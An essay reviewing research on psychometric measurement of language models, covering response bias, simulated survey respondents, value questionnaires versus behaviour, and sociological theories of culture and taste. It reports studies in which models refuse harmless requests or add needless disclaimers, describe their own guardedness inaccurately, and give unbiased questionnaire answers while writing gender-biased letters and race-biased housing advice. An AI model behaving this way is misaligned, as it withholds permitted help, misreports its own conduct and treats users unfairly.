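A structure with one factor per trait fits GPT-4's answers almost as well as people's, but neither fit is good enough. The more detailed structure improves the fit for people and worsens it for GPT-4. When the questionnaire's designers also allowed for people's tendency to agree, the human fit became acceptable or nearly so, but the same calculation produced no solution for any of the language models. Sühr and colleagues therefore couldn't compare loadings and intercepts, which makes sense only if the basic structure fits both groups.

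The descriptions of the fictional people may be part of the problem. They consisted of short statements such as "I love to hike", which gave the models little information about some traits, such as anxiety or tidiness. The models are also from 2023. A fairer test would compare many current models answering as themselves. For example, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 244 models in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026). But these came from only 49 families, and models that share most of their training are not independent respondents as 244 strangers would be.

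### How high consistency hides the problem

A response bias can make answers to different items rise and fall together, just as a trait can. Llama 2's alpha of 0.85, which would look good in a human study, could therefore reflect a response bias rather than a trait.

On scales with few or no reversed items, Meyer and colleagues found an average correlation between items of 0.61 across models. By the formula used for the VSM 2013, that gives a four-item scale an alpha of 0.86. Suppose bias alone causes the correlation, and the designer reverses two of the four items. Once the reversed answers are flipped, two of the six pairs of items still correlate at 0.61, but the other four correlate at −0.61. Rewording two items has lowered the average correlation to −0.20 and alpha to about −2.1, with no change in the models.

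The real data followed this pattern. Across 29 scales and tasks, the correlation between the share of reversed items and the consistency of answers was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on scales with almost no reversed items, and zero or below on balanced ones. The pattern held in all ten versions of the prompt, including some that listed the answer options in reverse.

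Lin describes another possible cause of a misleadingly high alpha, called factorial collapse. If post-training makes a model endorse whatever sounds admirable, its answers to items about kindness, diligence and honesty may merge into one general factor of good behaviour. Reversed items would not expose this, because a model that favours admirable answers would also reject items that describe unkindness. Researchers would have to check whether the traits remain distinct.

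### Simulated employees in Lithuania

When models stand in for survey respondents, the same failures can change a study's conclusions. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real respondents to a spring 2020 survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, and had the models complete the survey in their place. The survey had 68 items on attitudes towards change, engagement and performance at work.

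The models got the direction of many relationships right. Changing a profile's role at work moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real employees. But the simulated answers varied too little within a questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19 for real people. A simple classifier could tell simulated questionnaires from human ones almost perfectly.

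The researchers combined six aspects of similarity, including correlations, reliability and factor structure, into one score with a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical procedure that drew random answers with the patterns found among other employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. So a researcher with some human data could do just as well without the language model.

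The simulated data also suggested causes that the human data didn't support. The original study had found that employees with better attitudes towards change performed better partly because they were more engaged. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven other indirect effects of this kind that did not appear in the human data, and four were significant in the simulated data. Some of these effects may be real but too weak to detect among 263 people. In a more direct test, a formula fitted to simulated answers predicted real employees' answers less accurately than guessing the average every time. Telling the models to avoid the known biases or showing them examples of real answers did not solve the problem.

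A model's factor structure can also appear to match the human one by chance. Researchers often compare two sets of loadings with Tucker's φ, which is 1 if they are proportional. If three items have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in people and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in a model, φ is still 0.98, although the strongest item in one group is the weakest in the other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė allowed for this by shuffling the items and recalculating φ. On the engagement scale, ten of the 37 models matched the human loadings no better than shuffled items did.

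### Lin's two kinds of validity

Invariance is only part of the evidence that a score means what its name suggests. Lin's dual-validity framework draws on two traditions in psychology, one of which is psychometrics. To establish what a score means, psychometricians look at whether the items cover the concept, how respondents arrive at their answers, whether the answers have the expected structure, whether scores relate to other things as predicted, and what follows from using the scores. Factor analysis tests the structure of the answers. A model that has memorized a well-known questionnaire could reproduce that structure perfectly and still not arrive at its answers in the way the questionnaire assumes.

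Correlations between tests need the same caution. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, and found that scores on related tests correlated as theory predicts. This supports the tests, but a shared response bias can also produce such correlations if the tests contain few reversed items. The scores were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the items slightly, but much less stable when they reordered the answer options.

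The other tradition in Lin's framework concerns cause and effect. Experimenters ask whether their manipulation alone produced a change and whether the result would hold elsewhere. A study of cultural prompting needs both traditions. If a model scores higher on individualism in English than in Arabic, the researcher has to rule out a difference in translation and show that the scale works the same way in both languages. Otherwise the language may have changed only the intercept. Lin cites an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that earlier researchers had reported for GPT models. A researcher who changed the labels along with the cultural setting could mistake the labels' effect for an effect of culture.

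A researcher needs measurement invariance to say that a model is individualistic or shares American values, but not to say that its answers to certain questions resemble those of Americans.

### If human scales fail too

A defender of these evaluations can point out that human data often fail the same tests. The WVS indices may not be invariant across countries, the four-item scales of the VSM 2013 had very low alphas in human samples, and the BFI-2 missed the usual cut-offs until its designers allowed for acquiescence. If those failures don't stop social scientists from comparing people, it seems unfair to reject a model's scores for a CFI below 0.95.

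Welzel's defence is a good argument against treating a cut-off as decisive, but it doesn't justify the models' scores, because models fail in different ways from countries. On all five traits that Meyer and colleagues tested, people's answers to reversed items run in the opposite direction, as they should, while the differences between models run the wrong way. Researchers who study countries mostly dispute whether averages are comparable. For the models that Sühr and colleagues tested, the items did not even group together as intended. Welzel's defence also depends on evidence from outside the questionnaire. There is plenty of it for countries, but for a model it would have to come from the model's behaviour.

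### Scales written for models

Sühr and colleagues propose replacing human tests with new ones built around the ways models actually differ. They compare a model's personality score to the reading from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which has no pulse.

For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits that matter in chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models. Answers to the 240 rating-scale items formed five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Alpha was at least 0.93 for each factor, and the factors were distinct from the human personality traits he also measured.

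The new vocabulary did not solve the other problems. The five factors fit the data poorly (CFI = 0.65), and a model's answers to direct statements were unrelated to its choices in short scenarios about the same habits (average correlation of −0.07). The self-descriptions also barely matched how people rated the models' behaviour. The factors reappeared when Contreras compared the first fifteen runs with the last fifteen, but both halves came from the same 25 models, whose answers hardly changed between runs. In a harder test that left out one developer at a time, most factors remained, but the verbosity factor changed substantially without OpenAI's four models.

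Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier fix, which is to reverse the answer scale on half the items of an existing questionnaire. This might separate bias from content without rewriting any questions, but nobody has tested it yet. It would also keep the questions that people have already answered. Contreras's scales can rank models by how guarded they claim to be, but they can't show whether a model is closer to Sweden or Egypt, because people in those countries haven't been asked questions such as how often they add an unnecessary disclaimer.

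## Stated values and conduct

Even a questionnaire that worked the same way for models and people would measure only what they say. A model that rates fairness as very important might still treat people unfairly in the letters it writes about them. Sociologists have long disagreed about whether researchers can infer people's conduct from their stated values.

### Whether values explain what people do

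Ann Swidler introduced her tool kit as an alternative to the idea that people first adopt values and then act to achieve them. In *Culture in Action* (1986), she discussed the claim that poor people stay poor because they value different things from the middle class. Surveys had found that the two groups wanted much the same things. Swidler thought they differed in the skills, habits and manners they could draw on. People build what she called strategies of action from what they are already good at, so two people with the same values may live very differently. She made an exception for unsettled times, such as a revolution, when people try to live by an explicit ideology.

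In *The shallowness of deep culture or the deepness of shallow culture?*, Lizardo uses Mother's Day to explain Swidler's later version of the argument. People who live far from their mothers call them that day because not calling would look like ingratitude. Someone who treasures the day and someone who finds it silly both call, so asking them how much they value it wouldn't predict who calls. In *Culture and Social Psychology*, Lizardo points out that the same person can be a true believer about marriage and merely follow convention in business.

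Stephen Vaisey replied in *Motivation and Justification* (2009) that sociologists had underestimated values because they relied on interviews. When American teenagers were asked how they tell right from wrong, they could rarely state a clear principle. But a survey had also asked them what they would do if they were unsure: whatever made them happy, whatever helped them get ahead, what a parent or teacher advised, or what God or scripture said. Their choice strongly predicted their behaviour in a later round of the survey. Vaisey compared an interview with describing a suspect to a sketch artist, and a fixed-choice survey with picking the suspect out of a line-up, because people can often recognize a face they can't describe.

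However, the teenagers reported their own behaviour, and Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan distrust such reports. In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), they use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. One of their examples is a study from the 1930s by Richard LaPiere, who travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. Only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to ask these businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests, more than 90% of those that answered said no. Jerolmack and Khan conclude that sociologists who want to explain behaviour should observe it directly.

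Vaisey argued in his published reply, *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy*, that the study of culture needs many methods. Michèle Lamont and Swidler herself also defended interviews that year. They thought it too narrow to ask only whether attitudes match behaviour, because interviews can also show how people classify and rank one another.

LaPiere's result is less damaging to Vaisey's claim than it looks. Vaisey's claim was about which teenagers were more likely to behave in a certain way, and answers can rank people correctly even when they are badly wrong on average. LaPiere showed that stated policies can be wrong about almost every case, but he recorded only one refusal, so there was hardly any variation in behaviour for the policies to predict.

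Lizardo thinks part of the disagreement comes from treating all culture as one kind of thing. He separates declarative culture, which people can put into words and use to deliberate or justify themselves, from nondeclarative culture, the skills, habits and associations people build up through long repeated experience. Pierre Bourdieu's term habitus covers much of the second kind. Swidler's doubts about values may apply to stated beliefs but not to habits.

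### What each view predicts for a language model

None of these sociologists was writing about language models, but their views lead to different predictions if a model is the respondent.

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swidler | The values a model expresses depend mostly on the situation | Questionnaire answers predict a model's choices in very different situations |
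| Vaisey | Fixed-choice answers predict what a model does better than its own account of its principles | The written account predicts at least as well |
| Jerolmack and Khan | Answers about values are no substitute for examining the work a model does | Models with high scores reliably behave accordingly in ordinary tasks |
| Lizardo | Answers predict a model's reasoned judgements better than its habits, such as its choice of adjectives | Answers predict both equally well |

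Talk is harder to separate from conduct in language models than in people. A person's praise of honesty is easy to distinguish from honest behavior, but most of what a model does is writing. A reference letter that undersells a female candidate, for example, is conduct even though it consists only of words. The useful comparison for models is between what a model writes about itself and what it writes when someone gives it a task.

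Vaisey's line-up analogy also depends on people finding it easier to recognize something from memory than to describe it. A model answers both fixed-choice and open questions by predicting text, and unlike the teenagers, it can usually describe moral principles fluently. Its choice from a list may depend on a preference for the option labelled A.

In Lizardo's account, people learn declarative culture mainly through language and nondeclarative culture through practice. A language model learns both facts and habits of phrasing by adjusting the same parameters during training, mostly on text. A model could still reject a stereotype when asked about it and repeat it in a story, but this would not show that it has two memory systems.

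Models also face no good equivalent of the social pressure people feel on Mother's Day. A model has no reputation to protect in a conversation, and it normally has no memory of a questionnaire it answered in an earlier one. Human judgements favoured some of its answers during post-training, but that pressure ended before the conversation began. Two conversations with a model have only the model itself in common, whereas the teenagers who answered Vaisey's survey again also shared a past with their earlier selves.

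### Questionnaire answers and written answers

In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave Schwartz's PVQ-40 and 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models (20 chat and 15 base). For each situation, a model rated ready-made responses one at a time, chose between pairs of them, and wrote its own answer without seeing them. Another program then inferred which of Schwartz's ten values the written answer supported or opposed.

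Didenko and colleagues cite this study for the correlation of about 0.04 between questionnaire answers and free text. The average rankings show where the two measures differ.

| Value | Rank in the questionnaire | Rank in written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 2 |
| Stimulation | 6 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 4 |
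| Tradition | 8 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 10 |

To compare two rankings of n things, Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between the two ranks of each thing:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The squared differences in the table add up to 140, so ρ = 1 − 840/990 = 0.15. The questionnaire averages cover 14 configurations, and the written-answer averages cover 34. The researchers also calculated a correlation within each of the 14 configurations that had both. The median was 0.04, and the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.46. With only ten values to rank, the correlation between two random rankings would fall between −0.33 and 0.33 about two-thirds of the time.

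Universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, fell from second place to ninth largely because the situations seldom involved it. For example, a model helping someone with a divorce has little reason to discuss protecting the rainforest. The program found universalism in only about 4.5% of the written answers, but nearly all of those answers supported it. The result therefore doesn't show that models act against their stated values.

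The results also depend on which program identifies the values. The main one found no value in 47% of the written answers. Another, which detects whether a value is present but not whether the text supports it, ranked universalism first in the same answers. Chetvergov and colleagues say the near-zero correlation is expected because the questionnaire's items and format differ from those of the situations. The correlation is good evidence that evaluators can't use a PVQ-40 profile to predict the values in a model's free text, but much weaker evidence of hypocrisy.

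The measures agreed better when they concerned the same situations. In the ten configurations that passed all the study's checks, models chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half and 50% expected by chance. The value rankings derived from a model's ratings and from its choices had a median correlation of 0.73. Rankings from written answers had a correlation of 0.44 with those from ratings and 0.50 with those from choices. Some of this difference comes from the study's design, since models rated and chose among the same ready-made texts but composed the written answers themselves.

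A single model can favor different advice when it rates responses, compares them and writes its own. In a situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to focusing on personal growth and building a support network. It then chose a different response in all eight of its comparisons. When it wrote its own answer, it advised consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources. These pieces of advice don't contradict each other, but an average of the three value profiles would not describe any of the answers.

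Models also preferred their own written answers to the ready-made responses when a later prompt asked them to choose, in all 17 configurations with sufficient data. The median preference was 0.79 on a scale from −1 (always the other response) to 1 (always the model's own), counting only choices that stayed the same when the order of the responses changed. The models' own answers may have been better, because a model could fit its answer to the situation, but the preference still makes it hard to dismiss the written answers as random.

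### Generous wizards

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) compared models' value scores with their decisions about how much money to give. They had the models play 60 characters from J. R. R. Tolkien's novels. Each character filled in the PVQ-40 after a short conversation about a topic such as chess or grammar. In a separate test, after the same kind of conversation, each character decided how many coins, from 0 to 10, to give a beggar.

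In the more stable models, including Mixtral and Qwen-72B, characters who scored high on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored high on power and achievement gave less, as expected. But the correlations were all below 0.3.

These correlations could not have been much higher, because neither measure was stable. When only the topic of the earlier conversation changed, Mixtral's ranking of the characters on a value correlated with its previous ranking at 0.43 on average. For donations, the figure was 0.31. Two measures can't be expected to agree much better with each other than each agrees with itself. A standard formula puts the limit at the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

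√(0.43 × 0.31) = 0.37.

The limit is approximate, partly because the researchers compared scores and donations after conversations on the same topic, which could raise the correlation. Still, a correlation near 0.3 would be most of the maximum the test could have found. The main problem was that Mixtral's characters drifted towards a similar profile as the conversation grew from 3 messages to 43, which lowered the stability of its value rankings from 0.42 to 0.15.

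These models are now old, and the study tested how well they played a role. A model that plays a miser badly might still behave consistently when it isn't playing a role. Didenko and colleagues also mention a study by Shen and colleagues that compared the weight a model gave a value with its ratings of matching actions. That study also found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3, some not significant and some negative.

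### Reference letters, neighbourhoods and advice

Jung and colleagues compared 16 models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality with the models' behaviour on matching tasks. They chose tasks that people might really give a chatbot.

To test for sexism, they asked the models for reference letters for men and women and counted words linked to gender stereotypes, such as words about warmth. To test for racism, they had users who differed only in race ask where to live in large American cities, and checked whether the models recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. To test morality, they asked the models for advice on dilemmas, such as whether to stand up to an authority figure, and used GPT-4o to classify which moral foundation the advice supported.

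The correlations between scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. Models with the least sexist or racist questionnaire answers tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on the sexism questionnaire but filled letters for women with praise for their warmth and generosity. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but differ more in their housing recommendations.

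Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions trigger a trained caution, while a request for a letter does not. An item claiming that women are too easily offended is obviously about sexism, and post-training may have taught a model to reject it. This fits Lizardo's distinction fairly well, since the questionnaire captures an explicit judgement and the letter captures a habit of phrasing. It also supports Jerolmack and Khan's advice, because a company that relied on the questionnaire would have picked the wrong model.

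The negative correlations need some caution. With 16 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and related models are not independent cases. The paired measures may also be too different to expect agreement. For example, one measures hostility toward women and the other measures a tendency to call them warm. Studies of people, though, have linked higher scores on this sexism questionnaire to harsher evaluations of female applicants and fewer recommendations for management, so it was reasonable to expect some relation.

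### Whether 25 models behave as they describe themselves

Contreras checked whether models had the chatbot habits that his own questionnaire asked about, so a defender of questionnaires could not blame any mismatch between answers and conduct on vocabulary meant for describing people.

He wrote 20 ordinary requests that invited these habits without demanding them, and collected five replies to each from 25 models, 2,500 in all. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies, and three language models rated all of them. The people and the model judges agreed moderately well about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

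Unreliable measurement could explain most of the gap in the donation task, but not here. The human ratings were consistent enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the habit. They were most reliable for guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse, yet their correlation with self-description on that habit was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded.

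Verbosity came closest to agreement, at 0.40, although its confidence interval included zero. Models that rated themselves as wordy didn't write noticeably longer replies (a correlation of 0.12 with word count), but they were somewhat more likely to offer further help unprompted.

Responsiveness is a broad factor that covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request. Models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by the model judges but at 0.18 with ratings by people. An evaluator who used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Contreras treats the difference as suggestive because it is barely significant and rests on 25 models.

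The study measured habits of style and caution, which are not quite values, and used only four requests for each habit. But it compared chatbots' answers to questions written for them with replies that people had read, and found almost no relation. Evaluators who want to predict a model's conduct from its self-reported values therefore need to show that values are an exception. Vaisey's success with teenagers is not enough, because he first had to show that their choices predicted something.

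### Situations based on Hofstede's dimensions

*CDEval* (2023), by Yuhang Wang and colleagues, keeps Hofstede's dimensions but replaces his questions with short scenarios. Each scenario has two options, one for each end of a dimension. For example, a model might have to choose whether a team should follow its manager's plan or vote on the decision. The scenarios cover seven areas of life, including family, work and education. As in GYROval, the score is the share of a model's choices at one end of the dimension, so a model that chooses the high-power-distance option in 60 of 100 scenarios scores 0.60 for power distance.

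CDEval's forced-choice format avoids Hofstede's constants and questions about a model's health or boss. But a score of 0.60 is not equivalent to a country score of 60, because it depends on how tempting CDEval's researchers made each option. Didenko and colleagues, who borrowed the format for GYROval, note two further problems. First, CDEval weights its prompt templates separately for each model, so two models may in effect receive different tests. Second, when CDEval's researchers let GPT-4 answer six items freely, five of the answers favoured neither option. The forced choice had made GPT-4 appear to take sides on questions where it would normally have described both sides.

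In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2024), Julia Kharchenko and colleagues instead asked models for advice. The requests concerned five of Hofstede's dimensions and were presented as coming from users in 36 countries, sometimes in those countries' languages. According to *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026), the models could distinguish opposing values but did not apply them consistently in their advice, even when told the user's country.

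Giving advice is closer to what models do every day than answering a questionnaire, and Swidler would expect the gap between knowing a value and using it. The models were not clearly wrong, though. This kind of benchmark treats advice as better if it follows the country's score, so it favors advice that tells a user from a collectivist country more about duties to the family. This is the ecological fallacy again, since the user may be asking for advice precisely because she disagrees with her family.

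Negru and colleagues collected statements from Kialo, a debating website, and kept 281 that seemed relevant to one or more of Hofstede's dimensions. GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 then set out the arguments on both sides and agreed or disagreed with each statement. Agreeing with a statement earned a score between −2 and +2 on a dimension, and disagreeing earned the same score with the opposite sign. For example, agreeing that unpaid internships should be banned lowered a model's power distance score.

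The study's main finding is that American and Chinese models differ in the same direction as American and Chinese people on all six dimensions. But the comparison used only the statements that the two groups of models had answered differently. When one group agrees with a statement and the other disagrees, the scoring rule gives them opposite scores, so this selection makes any difference look much larger. Matching all six directions by luck would still be unlikely. The chance would be about one in 64 if the dimensions were independent, but they are not, because one statement can count towards several.

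The researchers also report scores on all the relevant statements, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows the gaps between models, on a scale four points wide, when each pair answered in its developers' language.

| Dimension | American average and Chinese average | GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Individualism | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
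| Masculinity | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Under 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Indulgence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

On every dimension, the two American models differ more from each other than the American average differs from the Chinese average. These results, from only two models per country, are therefore poor support for the claim that models reflect the values of the country where their developers work. Earlier studies with Hofstede's own questionnaire mostly found Chinese models closer to the United States than to China.

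The labels raise another difficulty. The same four models labelled which statements were relevant to a dimension and what agreement with them meant. Four people checked a sample and accepted about 95% of the relevance labels. But when they scored the statements themselves, any two of them differed by more than a point on average for power distance, individualism and masculinity. This is understandable, because people can agree with a statement for reasons unrelated to the dimension. For example, the study counts support for keeping Britain in the European Union, if the only alternative is a hard Brexit, as a sign of uncertainty avoidance, but a person might support it for the sake of trade.

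These statements are more natural than Hofstede's items, but agreeing with them is still a reported attitude. A model that says it supports banning unpaid internships might still help an employer advertise one.

### Values in real conversations

*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, avoids staged situations by examining what Claude wrote to its users. The researchers took about 700,000 anonymized conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the roughly 308,000 that called for more than facts. Most involved Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The researchers used a language model to identify the values that Claude's replies expressed. This produced 3,307 different labels, which they sorted into five groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

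The most common values were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Others depended on the topic. Healthy boundaries came up often when users wanted advice about relationships, and historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. In about 28% of the conversations, Claude strongly supported the values its users expressed. It strongly resisted them in about 3%, often because a user wanted something harmful.

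This is the kind of evidence that Jerolmack and Khan ask for, and the dependence on topic is consistent with Swidler's work. A questionnaire designed for people would not have given professionalism so much prominence. The study also covers a wider range of requests than any team of researchers could have invented.

But counts of values in real conversations don't show what would have happened with a different adviser or user. If Claude stresses healthy boundaries to people who complain about their partners, the count can't show whether another model, or a good friend, would have said the same. It also can't show whether Claude would answer users from Egypt and the Netherlands differently, because they may bring different problems. How often a value appears depends partly on what people ask about, just as universalism was rare in Chetvergov's written answers because few situations called for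 it.

Claude also often repeated values that the user had raised first. When a user who wants to honour her grandparents receives a plan for honouring them, the label "respect for elders" may describe her values more than Claude's. The labelling was also done by Claude models, which may have shared the assumptions behind the replies they read. Some requests never appear in the data, because people who expect a lecture about their religion or politics may ask elsewhere.

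Only Anthropic could do the count, because outsiders have no access to the conversations. Outsiders could still study what the count leaves out. They could send several models a common request, such as how to tell one's parents about an unsuitable fiancé, changing only the user's country, and have people from those countries read the replies.

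## Measuring taste, class and meaning instead of national values

Cultural sociologists often care more about differences within a society than about national averages. These differences include who listens to opera and what other people conclude from it, which a country's individualism score doesn't measure. A few sociologists have now looked for the same differences in what language models write.

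### Habitus and distinction

The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu set out the best-known theory of taste in *Distinction* (1979), using French surveys about music, art, food and furniture. Teachers in higher education, for example, were much more likely than manual workers to prefer Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers more often chose *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu explained such patterns by habitus, the lasting tastes, habits and expectations that people acquire from the conditions they grow up in. People apply these across different parts of life, mostly without noticing, so someone who grew up with little money may learn to like both filling food and plain, solid furniture.

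Distinction is the use of taste, deliberate or not, to mark social rank. Opera can signal education only while most people avoid it. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "middlebrow", a label that makes sense only to people who already separate high culture from low. The social meaning of a taste depends on its relation to other tastes and to the people who hold them, so a single survey item can't capture it.

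Developers shape a language model, as childhood shapes a person's habitus. *Autocompleting inequality*, an analysis of developers' documentation, argues that post-training changes how a model reproduces inequality, and that commercial needs drive post-training more than any other value. The comparison with habitus is limited, because most people speak from one social position, or a few over a lifetime, whereas a chatbot can speak as a professor and then as a hairdresser in the same afternoon.

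In *The sociocultural roots of artificial conversations*, Rama and Airoldi (2025) conducted 39 interviews with ChatGPT, Gemini and Replika, an artificial companion app. They first asked the chatbots to impersonate people in different occupations, including humanities professors, computer scientists, construction workers and hairdressers. The tastes and lifestyles the chatbots described differed by class in regular ways, and these differences also depended partly on how each chatbot was designed.

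An interview suits Bourdieu's theory better than a rating from 1 to 5, because holidays, meals and music can all come up in one conversation. But the chatbots were playing roles, so the regularities show that the models associate occupations with tastes, not that ChatGPT has a class position of its own. Real professors and construction workers also differ in taste, so a researcher has to know how large the real differences are to tell whether the models exaggerate them.

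### Simulated music lovers

Ma's team could make that comparison because a representative sample of Americans had said, in the 2012 Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, whether they liked to listen to each of 17 kinds of music. For each of 9,249 respondents, the researchers wrote a prompt that described the person's age, sex, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, income and urban or rural home, and gave the year as 2012. GPT-4.1 answered 30 times as each person, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answered 15 times each, for a total of 554,940 simulated respondents. All three models date from early 2025.

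| Percentage who like it | Real respondents | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic rock | 51 | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Country | 44 | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| Jazz | 28 | 65 | 57 | 32 |
| Gospel | 26 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Folk | 19 | 82 | 61 | 45 |
| Hip-hop | 19 | 18 | 19 | 24 |
| Reggae | 16 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| Opera | 10 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Average of all 17 genres | 24 | 46 | 46 | 40 |

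The simulated Americans liked seven or eight of the 17 genres on average, while real respondents liked about four. Since the 1990s, sociologists have described high-status Americans as "omnivores", who enjoy both popular and highbrow genres. Ma and colleagues call the simulated respondents super-omnivorous.

A general tendency to say yes can't be the whole explanation, because all three models underestimated the popularity of reggae and Latin music. The models also didn't simply give the most typical answer for each kind of person. Fewer than one in five Americans liked folk music, so the typical answer was almost always no, yet GPT-4.1 answered yes 82% of the time.

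The researchers also tested whether the models portrayed privileged people best, as the usual account of Western bias would suggest. They compared each real person with the simulated version using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of the genres liked by at least one of them that only one of them likes. If a woman likes country, gospel and classic rock, and her simulated version likes these plus folk, blues and bluegrass, they differ on three of six genres, so the distance is 0.5. The distance was larger for richer, better-educated and white respondents, contrary to the usual account, but it was also larger for women, which fits that account. These differences are weak evidence either way, because these characteristics, together with age and urban residence, explained only 6% of the variation, and the result for race reversed when the researchers counted only popular genres. The study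 also covered only Americans, so it can't show whether models portray Americans better than Egyptians.

Bourdieu's theory gives more weight to the pattern among tastes than to the popularity of any one of them. To compare the patterns, the researchers calculated Cramér's V, a measure of association, for all 136 pairs of genres. For two yes-or-no questions it comes to

V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)),

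where a is the number of people who like both genres, b and c are the numbers who like only the first or only the second, and d is the number who like neither.

The average V was similar in the two samples, 0.264 for real respondents and 0.247 for simulated ones, but different pairs of genres were associated. Across the 136 pairs, the real and simulated values correlated at only 0.06. For blues and classic rock, V was 0.40 among real Americans and 0.04 in the simulation, while for hip-hop and bluegrass it was 0.07 and 0.61.

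Part of the drop for blues and classic rock comes from a limit on V. GPT-4.1 made 96% of its listeners like classic rock and 74% like blues, and with those percentages V can't exceed 0.34. The rise for hip-hop and bluegrass is easy to misread, because V doesn't show whether an association is positive or negative. If 40 people out of 100 like both genres, 40 like neither, 10 like only the first and 10 like only the second, V is 0.6. It is also 0.6 if 10 like both, 10 like neither, 40 like only the first and 40 like only the second. The simulated fans of hip-hop may therefore have avoided bluegrass, which would suggest that the models treated each genre as a marker of a different kind of person.

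The differences between social groups fit this reading. Real women were 11 percentage points more likely than comparable men to like Broadway musicals, and in the simulation the gap was about 56 points. Real women were also 5 points more likely to like country music, but this less stereotypical difference almost disappeared in the simulation. Income had hardly any effect on whether real respondents liked classical music. Its effect in the simulation was about 17 times as large, which reminded the researchers of mid-twentieth-century class hierarchies. They found the models least accurate about race. Researchers at Penn State found a similar problem in open-ended answers. A chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman brought up gospel music, tough love and natural hair care, and simulated characters generally used more stereotypical language than comparable real people.

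One possible explanation is that people write about taste mostly when it sets one group apart from another, so training text links opera with money far more often than it mentions rich people who are bored by opera. The prompts also gave the models little else to work with. A person guessing a stranger's taste in music from seven facts would use stereotypes too, but probably wouldn't conclude that 99% of Americans like classic rock.

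### How word embeddings measure meaning

Before chatbots, sociologists measured such associations directly in text with programs such as word2vec, which give each word a position, written as a list of numbers called a vector or embedding. In *The Geometry of Culture* (2019), Austin Kozlowski, Matt Taddy and James Evans used these vectors to trace what class meant in books over the twentieth century.

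They began with pairs of words that differ mainly in wealth, such as "rich" and "poor", or "affluent" and "impoverished". Subtracting the second vector from the first gives a direction that leads from poverty to wealth. A single pair is unreliable because "rich" also describes cake and soil, so they averaged the differences over many pairs to get one axis, a. The position of another word w on this axis is the cosine of the angle between them:

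score = (w · a) / (|w| |a|).

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If "rich" minus "poor" is (2, 1) and "affluent" minus "impoverished" is (2, −1), the average is (2, 0). A vector of (3, 4) for "opera" then scores 6/(5 × 2) = 0.6, and a vector of (−4, 3) for "bingo" scores −8/(5 × 2) = −0.8. The people who wrote these texts would associate opera with wealth and bingo with poverty.

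To check the method, Kozlowski and his co-authors asked people to rate the class, gender and racial associations of various words, and found that the ratings correlated with the words' positions on the corresponding axes. This shows that the class axis captures what people associate with wealth, but it doesn't show how people actually spend their money, such as who buys opera tickets.

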